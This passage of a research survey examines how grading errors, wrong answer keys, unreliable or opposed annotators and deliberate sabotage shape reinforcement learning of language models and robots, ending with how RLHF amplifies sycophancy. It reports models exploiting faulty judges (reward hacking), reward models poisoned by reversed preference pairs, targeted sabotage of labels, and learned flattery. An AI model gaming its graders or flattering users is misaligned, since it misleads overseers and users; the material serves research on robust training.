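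In another run, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases common in good solutions, such as "first I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.2%, then fell as it kept going back over its reasoning until it ran out of space to give an answer. They take this as evidence that the model already knew how to solve the problems and that training mainly taught it when to use good reasoning habits. An attempt with a wrong final answer can still contain those habits, so rewarding it does less harm than one would expect.

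Tolerance for reversed verdicts depends on the model. In this study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of verdicts were reversed, and it did worse than the Qwen models even with correct rewards.

The effect of grading errors also depends on how they are grouped. Lv and colleagues say that reversing verdicts on individual attempts would do less harm than reversing all the verdicts on a question, but Gupta and Joshi cite a programming study that found the opposite. In that study, reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing all verdicts on up to 15% of questions lowered them by less than 2. This may be because the model's attempts at some questions are all correct. If a grader rejects all of them, they get equal rewards and the model learns nothing, but if it rejects just one, the model learns to avoid a correct solution.

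Lv and colleagues also trained graders, called reward models, on people's ratings of helpful answers, stopping the training at different points to get accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. They used each grader to train Qwen2.5-7B and asked GPT-4o to compare the resulting models' answers to 200 questions. Against the model trained with the 75% grader, the model trained with the 85% grader had a win rate only 4 percentage points higher than its loss rate. Against the model trained with the 65% grader, the difference was about 25 points. The least accurate grader also gave scores that were close together, so low accuracy may not be the only reason its model did worse.

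In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) made a wrong key like Zhu and Kang's by replacing a share of the correct answers with each model's most common wrong answer. When up to 30% of the answers were wrong, most models did nearly as well as with a correct key. Qwen models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models did noticeably worse with 50% wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which rarely appear in the text models learn from.

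Gupta and Joshi reconcile the findings of Lv and colleagues with those of Zhu and Kang by distinguishing random reversals from wrong answers that match the model's own mistakes. This distinction can't fully explain the disagreement, because Rahman and colleagues used wrong answers that matched the model's mistakes and still found considerable tolerance. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether to compare the trained model with its untrained baseline or with a model trained on clean data.

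Rahman and colleagues also tested why some models tolerate wrong answer keys better than others. The Llama model's reward on the training questions rose at almost the same rate with correct and wrong keys, which suggests that it was memorising answers. Its reasoning often didn't support its final answer, even when the answer was right. The researchers then trained the basic version of Llama-3.2-3B further on 52 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 worked solutions with full reasoning. After this preparation, the model improved even with 70% of the key wrong, while a standard version without the preparation stayed flat or got worse. Since both versions had the same architecture, this is good evidence that prior skill causes much of the tolerance.

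### Why a fully wrong key didn't destroy the model

If every answer in the key is wrong, no correct attempt earns a reward, so the true positive rate is zero. Some wrong attempts match the key and earn a reward. If 30% do, the false positive rate is 0.3 and J is −0.3. In Rad and colleagues' programming experiment, a J of just −0.1 ruined the model. Yet Zhu and Kang's model did slightly better on single attempts after training on wrong answers alone.

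A better explanation for this result is that a wrong key still teaches format, as Shao and colleagues suggested. Leftover right answers can't explain it, because Zhu and Kang had removed nearly all of them. An attempt can match the key only if it reaches an answer that the grader can read. Suppose that out of 100 attempts at a question, 40 give the right answer in the box, ten give the wrong answer in the key, 20 give other wrong answers and 30 never finish. All ten rewarded attempts have an answer in the box, compared with 60 of the 90 unrewarded ones. Training therefore favours both the wrong answer to this question and the habit of finishing. Only the habit helps on other questions, where a right answer doesn't count unless the attempt finishes and puts it in the box.

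In Zhu and Kang's experiments, rewarding any boxed answer worked at least as well as rewarding wrong answers, so the wrong answers seem to have taught the model nothing useful beyond format.

Format can't be the only factor, however. Using random numbers as labels also rewards only attempts with a readable answer, but it left the model well below where it started. The difference is probably in the quality of the attempts that happened to match the label. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* points out that a label affects this kind of training only if the model can produce the answer it specifies. A model's most common mistake often follows from mostly sound work, and Shao and colleagues suggest that many of their wrong answers were close to the truth. An attempt that matches a random label, such as 731 when the real answer is 12, has probably gone badly wrong.

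Such matches are rare, but GRPO gives rare successes a large weight. If one attempt in a group of 16 matches the key, its advantage is +3.9, while each of the others gets −0.3. If half the attempts match, the advantages are only +1 for those that match and −1 for the rest. The model therefore probably learns little from a random key on most questions and something very bad on a few. Zhu and Kang did not test this explanation.

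The wrong answers also have no rule in common. The key might list 17 for one question and 3√2 for the next, and learning those answers doesn't help the model work out what to write on a new question. Rad and colleagues' misleading grader, by contrast, approved every kind of failing program slightly more often than working ones, so a model could get approved more often on any problem by writing code that doesn't work.

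If this is right, feedback should do far more harm when it follows a reversed standard than when its mistakes are unrelated. Gupta and Joshi describe a study consistent with this, in which a model was trained with rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good response. Reversing the criteria lowered the model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some of them out did much less harm. A reversed criterion is wrong in the same way for every response it covers, so a model can learn to follow it.

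The benchmarks may also understate the damage, because J applies to the training questions and the benchmarks contain different ones. A model could learn to answer every training question wrongly without losing much accuracy elsewhere. Still, the mistakes in Zhu and Kang's key were somewhat related, because they all came from the same model. During training, that model's average reward was about two and a half times as high with the wrong key as with the correct one, which shows how easily it repeated its old errors. Its benchmark scores peaked after about 200 of the 600 steps and then fell, so longer training might have done more harm.

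These conclusions are inferred from experiments designed for other purposes. A direct test would compare training on an answer key with unrelated errors to training on one that repeats the same mistake throughout, and would track accuracy separately on the training questions and on new ones.

### When the pattern of errors matters more than the rate

Egashira, Vero and colleagues compared different patterns of grading error under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). They trained models on sums with several decimal numbers, whose answers a program could always check. They then added particular mistakes to the grader and tracked both the reward it gave and the model's true accuracy. The table shows the results, with percentages as reported by Gupta and Joshi.

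| Error in the grader | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | reached 85.6% |
| Random errors at moderate rates | slower learning, similar final level |
| Rejected correct answers in one common format | slower learning, similar final level |
| Approved answers that were nearly right | levelled off below the clean baseline |
| Approved any response with a feature compatible with sound working | levelled off at 64.3% |
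| Approved any response with a feature that led to poor working | collapsed to 0.6% |

Rejecting correct answers did little lasting harm because the model learned to avoid the format that triggered the rejections. Wrongly approving responses was much more dangerous because the model could earn approval by learning something easier than arithmetic.

The collapse shows a limit of J. The grader in the last row never rejected a correct answer, so its true positive rate was always 1 and its J could never be negative. Few responses had the feature at first, so J started close to 1. Under Rad and colleagues' theory, which assumes that errors are random, a grader with such a high J should train the model to be right almost all the time. But this grader approved every response with the feature and, among the rest, only the correct ones. On a question that the model got right 20% of the time, adding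 the feature raised its chance of approval from 20% to 100%.

Once nearly every response has the feature, nearly every response gets the same reward, so the model has little left to learn from. Accuracy then depends on what other behavior came with the feature. The grader's reward was close to perfect in both cases, but in one the model still worked through the sums properly, while in the other it switched to a style that produced arbitrary numbers.

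Egashira and colleagues also found that a grader with more errors can do less harm. When a grader wrongly approved answers both above and below the correct one, accuracy leveled off. A grader with lopsided errors made fewer mistakes, but accuracy could collapse. This is likely because the correct answer is in the middle of the first grader's approved range, so a model can keep aiming for it. With the second grader, aiming to one side is safer, so the model can learn to give wrong answers.

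How easily a model falls into such a pattern depends on how much more reward a response gets when it has the feature and how often the untrained model already produces it, both of which the researchers could measure. Gupta and Joshi report that the loss of accuracy tracked the product of the two. When the grader approved the feature only half the time, the model didn't learn to rely on it. A grader's flaw may be harmless for a model whose outputs never trigger it and serious for another that writes differently.

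The same thing happens with graders whose flaws nobody planted. In a study that Gupta and Joshi survey, a language model judged answers to mathematics problems, and five of ten training runs collapsed because the trained model had found outputs that the judge wrongly approved. In another, a weak judge of medical answers credited responses with meeting criteria they didn't meet. The share of newly credited criteria that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training. A stronger judge showed no such trend. Human experts who share a misconception would also make errors that a model can learn, though the model would have to find them through a reward model or many judgements.

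Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error determines the kind of outcome, while its rate determines how much harm it does. Random errors mostly slow learning, and errors that a model can trigger make its performance level off or collapse. Systematic errors that a model can't trigger fall in between, gradually reducing accuracy. The controlled experiments support this well, but the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks were mathematical, and some of the main results come from a single run.

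Occasional checks by a trustworthy grader help, but grading errors that would cause a collapse require frequent checks. Gupta and Joshi report that when Egashira and colleagues used a perfect grader on one training step in ten, models that would have levelled off kept improving, but more slowly. Preventing a collapse required a perfect grader on every second step, and even then the models kept producing the feature that the faulty grader rewarded.

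## Experiments with mixed groups of experts: reliable, guessing and opposed

A developer who employs several experts usually knows which of them gave each judgement, but most of the experiments so far pooled all the feedback without using this information. If one doctor on a panel of four always picks the worse answer and the others are always right, a model that treats every label alike is trained on 25% errors. Telling the doctors apart would let the model correct all of these errors by reversing that one doctor's votes.

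To test whether a model can learn which experts to rely on, researchers simulate the experts so that they know how reliable each one is. The groups usually mix reliable experts, guessing experts (who are right only as often as chance) and opposed experts.

### One teacher at a time

Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues worked out how a program should use feedback from a single unreliable teacher in *Policy Shaping* (2013). The teacher says "right" or "wrong" after an action. Earlier methods turned these verdicts into reward points, but their method, Advise, treats them as evidence about which action is best. For each action, the program subtracts the number of "wrong" verdicts from the number of "right" ones to get a balance, Δ. If there are two possible actions and the teacher's reliability is q, the feedback multiplies the odds of choosing the first action over the second by:

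(q / (1 − q))^(Δ₁ − Δ₂)

Suppose the first action is three verdicts ahead. If the teacher is right 80% of the time, that action's odds rise by a factor of 64. If the teacher guesses, the odds don't change, and if the teacher is right 20% of the time, they fall by a factor of 64. The logarithm of q/(1 − q), where q is the teacher's probability of being right, is also the weight that Shapley and Grofman derived for combining votes.

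Advise must be given q, the teacher's reliability, in advance. In *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021) had the program estimate q while it learned to play a small version of Pac-Man. The program gradually learns which moves are good from the points the game awards, whatever the teacher says. If the points make it clear that a move is best, and the teacher approved it twice and rejected it eight times, the program estimates q at 0.2.

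One experiment used eight simulated teachers whose reliability ranged from 0.2 to 0.9, and the program's estimates of their reliability converged to the true values. In runs with one teacher, a teacher who was right 20% of the time helped about as much as one who was right 80% of the time. Teachers who were right about half the time helped least. When the program assumed that every teacher was 80% reliable, the bad ones made it play much worse.

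This works because the game's points provide an independent check on the teacher. Yamagata and colleagues note that a low estimate can also mean the points reward the wrong behaviour and the teacher is right.

In *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions*, Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani (2020) trained simulated robots to sort objects and find their way through a maze. A simulated teacher judged every action, and the program treated every verdict as correct. The table shows the number of steps within which 99% of training runs succeeded, and the increase predicted by the formula for random errors, 1/(1 − 2ε)².

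| Verdicts reversed | Steps to learn sorting | Steps to learn the maze | Predicted increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 | 1 times |
| 10% | 892 | 871 | 1.6 times |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 | 6.3 times |
| 50% | did not learn | did not learn | no limit |

At 30% errors, sorting took 8 times as long and the maze 14 times as long, so the errors slowed both tasks more than the formula predicts. This may be partly because the table covers the unluckiest runs, which are slowed most by a streak of wrong verdicts.

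Adding a correct reward function did not restore learning when half the verdicts were wrong. The robot received a verdict after every action but a useful reward only occasionally, so the verdicts outweighed the reward. Yamagata and colleagues also combined feedback with a reward, but they used the reward to work out how much to trust the teacher.

Correct instructions helped much more. When the teacher also pointed to the action it wanted, the robot learned the maze within 135 steps, even though 30% of the verdicts were wrong and the robot had to work out what each gesture meant. Verdicts from many places in the maze all helped it interpret the same few gestures, so the errors averaged out faster. But when all the verdicts were correct and half the instructions were wrong, learning the maze took up to 1,756 steps, over four times as long as with no instructions.

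### When better experts did not give better learners

A more accurate expert doesn't always produce a better result. Seraj, Meng and Sylvain (2025), in *Contextual bandits with entropy-based human feedback*, studied programs that see a case, choose a label and find out only whether that choice was correct. When a program was unsure, it consulted a simulated expert, who either recommended a label or penalized the program for choosing one the expert would not have recommended. The researchers measured regret, the reward a program misses by not always making the best choice.

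On Delicious, a dataset with many possible labels, one program had the lowest regret with the least accurate expert. Its regret was 111 when the expert's recommendations were 20% accurate, 175 at 60% and 137 at 80%. With penalties, regret rose steadily from 101 at 20% accuracy to 140 at 80%.

Seraj and colleagues attribute this to lost exploration. The program always followed the expert's recommendation, so a good expert kept it from trying other options, while a bad one sent it to random labels from which it sometimes learned something new. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why regret with recommendations fell again between 60% and 80%. The researchers also chose whichever threshold of uncertainty for asking for help worked best, so a program with a bad expert may have asked less often.

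The effect also did not appear on another dataset, Bibtex, where the same program's regret stayed between 121 and 123 at every level of accuracy when it received recommendations. That difference is well within the variation between runs. Unlike a language model trained only on expert judgements, the program always received feedback on whether its choice was correct, so it never depended on the expert alone.

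### A trust value that can be negative

In most preference training there are no game points to check the experts against. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, present a method called TriTrust-PBRL that learns the reward model and each expert's reliability together, from the preference labels alone. It adds one number per expert, the trust value α, to the Bradley–Terry formula:

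P(expert picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(r(A) − r(B))))

When α is 1, this is the usual formula. When α is 0, the model represents an expert who guesses, and when α is −1, it represents one who tends to prefer the output with the lower score.

After each label, training changes the expert's trust value in proportion to the prediction error times the score gap, which is A's score minus B's. The prediction error is the expert's choice, coded as 1 for A and 0 for B, minus the probability the model gave to A. Suppose A scores two points higher than B and the expert's trust value is zero, so the model gives each choice a 50% chance. If the expert picks A, the change in trust is proportional to (1 − 0.5) × 2 = +1. If the expert picks B, it is proportional to (0 − 0.5) × 2 = −1. Over many pairs, a reliable expert's trust value therefore rises and an opposed expert's falls below zero.

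When trust in a guessing expert is zero, the expert's votes don't change it on average. If chance has raised trust to 0.5, the model assigns a 73% probability to a vote for A. A vote for A then pushes trust up by 0.54, while a vote for B pushes it down by 1.46. Since the guesser votes each way equally often, the average push is −0.46, which brings trust back towards zero.

Trust also determines how a vote changes the scores. If an opposed expert picks B and trust in that expert is full, the vote narrows A's lead with a force of 0.88. If trust has fallen to −1, the model already predicted a vote for B. The opposed expert's vote then becomes useful as mild support for A, widening the lead with a force of 0.12.

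The full method has several safeguards. It rescales the trust values so that the largest in magnitude is 1 or −1, because otherwise the trust of a consistent expert could grow without limit. It further reduces the influence of experts whose trust is near zero. It also starts with equal trust in every expert and a score of zero for every output, so the first labels count equally.

### Why the data can't show which side is right

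Suppose three doctors prefer an answer that warns about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and a fourth prefers an answer that says the combination is safe. The warning may be the better answer, with three reliable doctors and one opposed, or it may be the worse answer, with three opposed doctors and one reliable. In the formula, reversing the sign of every score and every trust value leaves their product unchanged, so both explanations predict the same votes, however many are collected.

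Hosseini and colleagues proved that, if the experts' comparisons overlap enough, this reversal is the only ambiguity that affects the ranking. They rely on the majority to resolve it. Since all experts start with equal trust, the first updates move the scores in the direction that most experts favour. Experts who agree with that direction then gain trust, which moves the scores further the same way.

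They tested this on simulated data with known true scores, running each group 200 times. A "reliable" expert chose the better of two outputs 73% of the time when the outputs' true scores were one standard deviation apart. The table shows how often the learned scores were the right way round.

| Group | Scores start at zero | Large random starting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Three reliable, one guessing | 100% | 18% |
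| Three reliable, one opposed | 100% | 36% |
| One reliable, three opposed | 0% | 62.5% |

When three of the four experts were opposed, the method learned the reverse of the truth every time and gave the one reliable expert negative trust. The majority determines what the method learns only if training starts from a neutral position, as the second column shows. If it starts from large random scores instead, those scores favour some outputs before any expert has voted, and experts who happen to agree with them gain trust early.

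The researchers also tried every possible mix of ten experts. Starting from zero, the method got the direction right about 99% of the time when reliable experts outnumbered opposed ones, about half the time when the two were equal in number, and failed when opposed experts outnumbered reliable ones. Guessing experts hardly affected the outcome unless the other two groups were nearly equal in number. This fits the extension of Condorcet's theorem in which only the average accuracy of a large group matters, because guessers pull that average towards one half but never past it.

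As with a single expert, a small set of trusted labels would show whether the scores are reversed. Scores that rank 80% of pairs correctly would rank only 20% correctly if reversed. In that case, checking them on 11 trusted pairs and going by the majority would give the right answer about 99% of the time. Hosseini and colleagues suggest outside checks of this kind for future work.

Experts are "opposed" only relative to the standard the developer has chosen. Hosseini and colleagues warn that where people legitimately disagree about values, reversing a dissenter's votes could override a valid minority view.

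### What guessing and opposed experts cost

Hosseini and colleagues then trained simulated robots with their method, TriTrust-PBRL, and with PEBBLE, a standard algorithm that weights all preference labels equally. When the task was to sweep an object into a hole, one opposed expert among four kept PEBBLE's success rate near zero. TriTrust-PBRL reached about 85%, compared with 100% for a robot trained directly on the true reward.

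In theory, equal weighting should still work with three reliable experts out of four, given enough labels. If the reliable experts never erred, the error rate would be 25%, which would require four times as many labels. But in this kind of training, the experts compare movements the robot has tried. A poor reward model leads the robot to try useless movements, and comparing these gives little information about how to succeed. This is especially harmful when success is rare.

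Replacing the opposed expert with a guessing one let every method learn, including PEBBLE. That change alone would halve the error rate, from 25% to 12.5%.

Another method, *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024), looks for labels that seem wrong, regardless of who gave them. It leaves out labels that strongly contradict the reward model's current prediction and reverses the most extreme ones. In the sweeping test, it succeeded about half as often as TriTrust-PBRL. *RIME* wasn't designed for an expert who is consistently opposed, and it can't use one suspicious label as a reason to doubt that expert's other labels.

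Cheng and colleagues also measured how far extra labels make up for random errors. The first two rows show the reward earned by simulated walking robots, and the third shows how often a robot arm managed to press a button.

| Task | 20% of labels reversed | 30% reversed | 30% reversed, twice as many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walker | 806 | 493 | 741 |
| Four-legged walker | 400 | 117 | 301 |
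| Button press | 92% | 39% | 80% |

These results agree well with the formula for random errors, which implies that training with 30% errors needs 2.25 times as many labels as training with 20%. Doubling the labels brought performance most of the way back to its level with 20% errors on all three tasks.

The same pattern appeared when Hosseini and colleagues varied the mix of experts and the number of comparisons on a walking task. With two reliable and three guessing experts, the robot performed poorly after 500 to 1,000 comparisons but well after 3,000 to 5,000. When opposed experts dominated the group, extra comparisons didn't bring the same improvement.

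If the method can identify an opposed expert, that expert is more useful than a guesser. With 500 comparisons, the group of two reliable and three guessing experts earned a reward of 263. Replacing one guesser with an opposed expert raised this to 533. The evidence is modest, because each result averages only five runs and the replacement helped in three of the four pairs of groups the researchers could compare. The advantage had disappeared by 3,000 comparisons, as one would expect once the other experts provide enough good labels.

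In a group with two reliable, two guessing and one opposed expert, the full method earned about 950. Without the safeguard that further reduces the influence of experts with low trust, it levelled off at about 550, because the guessers still had too much influence while the trust values were separating.

### Annotators of unknown quality in language model training

Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, brought a similar idea to language models. They trained Flan-T5 models, the largest of which has 780 million parameters, to answer questions with a fixed set of options. Their method gives each annotator an expertise value β between 0 and 1 and assumes that labels arise as follows, where K is the number of options:

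P(label) = β × (model's probability for that answer) + (1 − β)/K

REALM in effect assumes that an annotator answers as the model would with probability β and otherwise guesses. Suppose a model is 90% sure of one of two options and an annotator picks the other. Ordinary training pushes the model towards the annotator's answer with a gradient of 0.90. If β is 0.1, the gradient is only 0.02, because REALM attributes the disagreement to guessing. Since β can't be negative, REALM can ignore an opposed annotator but can't reverse their answers.

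The researchers simulated three annotators, who each labelled a different part of the data. The table shows the largest model's accuracy on PIQA, which has two options per question, and OpenBookQA, which has four. With correct labels, the model scored 77.8% on PIQA and 71.6% on OpenBookQA.

| Reliability of the three annotators | Average | PIQA, ordinary training | PIQA, REALM | OpenBookQA, ordinary training | OpenBookQA, REALM |
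|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 90%, 10% | 63% | 75.1% | 77.7% | 68.8% | 70.7% |
| 90%, 50%, 10% | 50% | 52.0% | 76.5% | 65.7% | 70.1% |
| 90%, 10%, 10% | 37% | 26.3% | 76.5% | 61.4% | 69.7% |

The PIQA column for ordinary training is one of the clearest demonstrations of the chance level in a language model. The model performed at about chance when labels were right half the time on average, and it learned to choose wrong answers when they were right 37% of the time, scoring 26.3%. That is close to the 24.9% that would come from reversing the answers of the model in the first row, which scored 75.1%, as the symmetry in Im and Li's theorem would suggest.

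With four options, the same annotators did much less harm. In the bottom row, 37% of the labels were correct and the other 63% were spread over three wrong answers, about 21% each, so the correct answer was still the most common label. Ordinary training reached 61.4%.

Ghiasvand and colleagues describe an annotator who is right 10% of the time as nearly random. That is reasonable when there are several options, but with only two, such an annotator is strongly opposed. In the bottom row of the PIQA results, opposed annotators outnumber the reliable one two to one, yet REALM found the right answers. When TriTrust-PBRL started from zero scores, it failed in every run with an opposed majority.

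The most likely reason is that Flan-T5 can already answer some questions correctly before this training. The reliable annotator's labels match its answers more often from the beginning, so that annotator keeps a higher β. The labels alone would fit the reversed answers better, since two annotators consistently support them. The mid-sized model's accuracy on PIQA fell during ordinary training, which also suggests that the bad labels overrode correct answers the model could already give. If this explanation is right, REALM would fail on subjects where the starting model can only guess or makes the same mistake as the annotators.

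REALM also worked on labels from real people. In one dataset, crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, and individual workers agreed with the reference answers between 9% and 100% of the time. The researchers kept the 150 workers with the lowest agreement and the 150 with the highest. With one label per comment, the mid-sized model reached 92.4% accuracy with REALM and 84.7% with ordinary training. With all the labels, it reached 93.5% with REALM and 84.9% when the labels were first combined by majority vote.

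This selection makes the gap between good and bad workers much wider than in an ordinary project. REALM made no measurable difference on a dataset of emotions labelled by trained raters of similar quality.

### Experts who are reliable on only some subjects

A single trust value averages a teacher's reliability over all questions, so it describes a specialist badly. Daniels-Koch and Freedman simulated four teachers who were each reliable on a different range of a robot's behaviour and close to guessing elsewhere. A walking robot trained with PEBBLE earned an average reward of 259 when each question went to a random teacher, and 890 when each went to the teacher who knew most about it. On a simpler balancing task, the same change raised the reward from 396 to 756, although results varied widely between runs.

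None of these teachers was opposed, and the best available teacher for a question was often good, so most of the loss came from asking the wrong teacher. But the program had exact information about each teacher's expertise, which a developer working with real experts would not have.

Some questions also had no suitable teacher, because they compared behaviour from two different specialisms. Choosing pairs of similar behaviours avoided this problem and raised the walker's reward to 950, but it lowered the reward on the balancing task to 580, possibly because the model learned little from very similar pairs. A panel of medical specialists has the same difficulty when comparing an answer that handles the heart well and the skin badly with one that does the opposite.

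Ghiasvand and colleagues learn a separate expertise value for each annotator on each subject. They trained a model on three sets of questions at once, with annotators whose reliability varied between sets. In the hardest version, with only one reliable annotator per subject and errors spread evenly over the wrong answers, the largest model reached 61.4%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training and 64.8% for training on correct labels. The method was given the set each question came from, and it is harder to find the limits of an annotator's expertise when questions aren't already sorted by subject.

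### Deliberate sabotage

Someone who wants to damage a model can act as a consistently opposed expert. In the experiments above, one saboteur among four experts stopped the robot from learning to sweep when all experts had equal weight. With signed trust values, the method counted that saboteur's votes in reverse. In the simulated groups whose scores started at zero, sabotage almost always failed as long as reliable experts outnumbered opposed ones. Guessing experts don't protect these groups, so in a group of ten with seven guessers, two saboteurs outweigh one reliable expert.

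Opposed experts are harder to exploit when they are inconsistent. Hosseini and colleagues tested three reliable experts alongside a fourth who reversed the correct preference half the time and otherwise answered reliably. The trust value for the fourth expert settled near zero, or slightly above zero when the expert reversed only a quarter of answers. In both cases trust matched the expert's average usefulness, and the method still learned the right direction in every run.

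That average becomes a weakness if the false answers all concern one subject. Suppose a saboteur contributes 1,000 of 10,000 labels, 900 of them honest and 100 false. The saboteur is 90% reliable overall and would probably earn high trust, and if everyone else is accurate, only 1% of the dataset is wrong. But if all 100 false labels are about a subject with only 50 honest labels, two thirds of the labels on that subject are wrong, and a model that can recognise the subject will learn the opposite of the truth about it.

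The overall share of bad feedback is therefore a poor guide to how much damage sabotage can do. Puri and Prakash's reward models learned to prefer harmful advice after training on just 1,000 reversed pairs, because no correct pairs contradicted the reversed ones. A check for targeted sabotage has to measure reliability separately for each subject that matters, with enough trusted answers on each.

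### Whether simulated experts stand in for people

Almost all of these results depend on simulated experts whose errors follow a formula. In a study at Apple, *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) compared labels from a simulated expert with labels from people. They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run. Fifty people judged each pair of movements, and the majority's choice became the human label. The simulated expert always preferred the movement that scored higher under the task's scoring formula.

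Performance was similar with both kinds of label until the tenth and last round of feedback, then diverged. The table shows the average reward after that round, as a share of the reward earned by a robot trained directly on the formula.

| Task | Human labels | Simulated labels |
|---|---|---|
| Stand | 61% | 96% |
| Walk | 80% | 91% |
| Run | 53% | 60% |

In the first round, human labels had worked better than simulated ones, although the two matched on only 58% to 75% of pairs. Metcalf and colleagues think this is because people could call a pair a tie. The simulated expert picked a winner every time, even early on, when the robot mostly flailed about. As the robot improved, people became less able to guide it towards movement that scored well under the formula.

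Human reliability changes during training, whereas most simulated experts keep the same error rate or the same sensitivity to a gap in scores. Simulations are useful for comparing methods and for showing that an opposed majority reverses what a model learns, but they are less useful for predicting how good a model can become, because human judgement may become unreliable once the model gets good.

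The comparison favours the simulated expert, since the same formula produced its labels and graded the robots. The human labellers may have wanted something slightly different. The robot trained on their labels to walk ran instead, with both feet off the ground at once, and they had evidently accepted that.

Agreement among the 50 people was no substitute for knowing who was reliable. It rose during training, even as the human labels became less useful. For standing and walking, training on the 100 first-round pairs with the most agreement gave worse results than training on 100 random pairs. For running, it gave only slightly better results.

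Real errors can also be less harmful than simulated ones. Cheng and colleagues asked five students with no background in robotics to compare pairs of attempts by a simulated robot learning to do backflips. Nearly 40% of their labels contradicted an expert-designed formula. If those errors had been random, the 100 labels would have been about as informative as four correct ones. Yet the robot trained with RIME learned to do several backflips in a row. The students probably made most of their errors on pairs where neither attempt was much better, or disagreed with the formula about what makes a good backflip.

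## Studies of real evaluators: errors that raters share

The students who judged backflips made many errors, but probably few that mattered. Much more accurate raters can do more harm if their errors are all on the same kind of pair.

### Right on average, wrong about flattery

Suppose a company pays people to compare chatbot answers. In nine pairs out of ten, neither answer flatters the user, and the raters pick the better one 90% of the time. In the remaining tenth, the worse answer flatters the user, perhaps by praising a weak business plan, and the raters pick the better one 20% of the time. Their average reliability is 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 20% = 83%.

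An average error rate of 17% would be little reason to worry if the errors were random. A developer could compensate by collecting about 2.3 times as many labels as with perfect raters. The developer could also ask several people to judge each pair and take the majority's choice.

| Raters per pair | Majority right on ordinary pairs | Majority right on flattering pairs | Majority right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
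| 1 | 90% | 20% | 83% |
| 3 | 97% | 10% | 89% |
| 11 | almost 100% | 1% | 90% |

Extra raters turn the labels on flattering pairs from mostly wrong to almost always wrong, but they raise overall accuracy, so paying for them looks like a success. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't reveal much either, because two raters would agree on 82% of ordinary pairs and 68% of flattering ones.

These raters choose independently and share only a weakness. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make the same distinction about the effects of stress on raters. The effects should average out over many labels if stress affects each rater's choices differently, but not if it persistently pushes choices in one direction, even when raters judge independently. Such a persistent push is still a hypothesis, and the paper has no data on it yet from real raters.

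The flattering pairs do more harm when the reward model can detect flattery. A model that can't detect it treats all pairs alike and scores the better answer about 1.6 points higher everywhere, which would be harmless. A model that can detect it learns from the ordinary pairs that being right is worth 2.2 points. To match the raters' choices in the flattering pairs, it must score the wrong answer 1.4 points higher, so flattery must be worth about 3.6 points. If the model simply adds the two values, it would then score a flattering wrong answer above a plain right one on any question, including questions for which no rater ever saw a flattering answer.

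Training the policy then makes flattering answers more common in the pairs that raters see in later rounds. Once 57% of pairs contain a flattering wrong answer, the raters' average reliability drops to one half, although no rater has become worse.

### How training amplifies agreement

Flattery of this kind is a form of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's beliefs even when they are false. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when training on human preferences makes sycophancy worse.

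They start from the usual goal of RLHF, a high score with a drift penalty. Write k for the strength of training, which is high when the penalty is weak. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight, e^(k × score), and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The share of answers that agree with the user's false belief changes by:

change in agreement = covariance(agreement, weight) / average weight

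The covariance is positive when agreeing answers tend to have higher weights than the rest, and that is exactly when training makes the model more sycophantic. If each answer either agrees or corrects the user, and a share s of the starting model's answers agree, the formula becomes:

change in agreement = s × (1 − s) × (average weight of agreeing answers − average weight of correcting answers) / average weight

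In the example, raters chose the flattering answer 80% of the time. This gives it a lead of 1.39 points and, at k = 1, four times the weight of the other answer. The table assumes that every agreeing answer has this lead over every correcting one.

| Agreement before training | After training, k = 1 | After training, k = 2 | After training, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 39% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 94% |
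| 50% | 80% | 94% | 98% |

A model that almost never accepts false claims is fairly safe under weak training, because it has little agreement with them to amplify. Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. But stronger training can weaken that protection, as the first row shows.

The effect of weak training depends only on the difference in average score between agreeing and correcting answers, but when training is strong, the few highest-scoring answers dominate and can reverse the effect. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which are unusually tactful, score 5. The average correction scores only 0.25, so weak training increases agreement. At k = 1, however, the average weight is 2.7 for agreeing answers and 8.4 for corrections, so agreement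 falls. Similarly, a few very high-scoring flattering answers could make strong training increase agreement even if corrections score higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues trace the gap in scores to the raters' choices on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's mistake and the other corrects it. They take the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer and average them over all mixed pairs. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the raters accurately, this average equals the gap in average score.

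Counting how often agreeing answers win can be misleading. If they win 60% of the time in nine out of ten mixed pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, they win 54% of the time overall. Yet the average score slightly favours correction, because the large deficit in the tenth pair outweighs the small advantages in the other nine.

Balancing the dataset between the two sides of a dispute doesn't remove this bias, since raters can reward answers that agree with the user, whichever side the user takes. They may do so because agreement feels kind, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters much, sycophancy should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but didn't test it.

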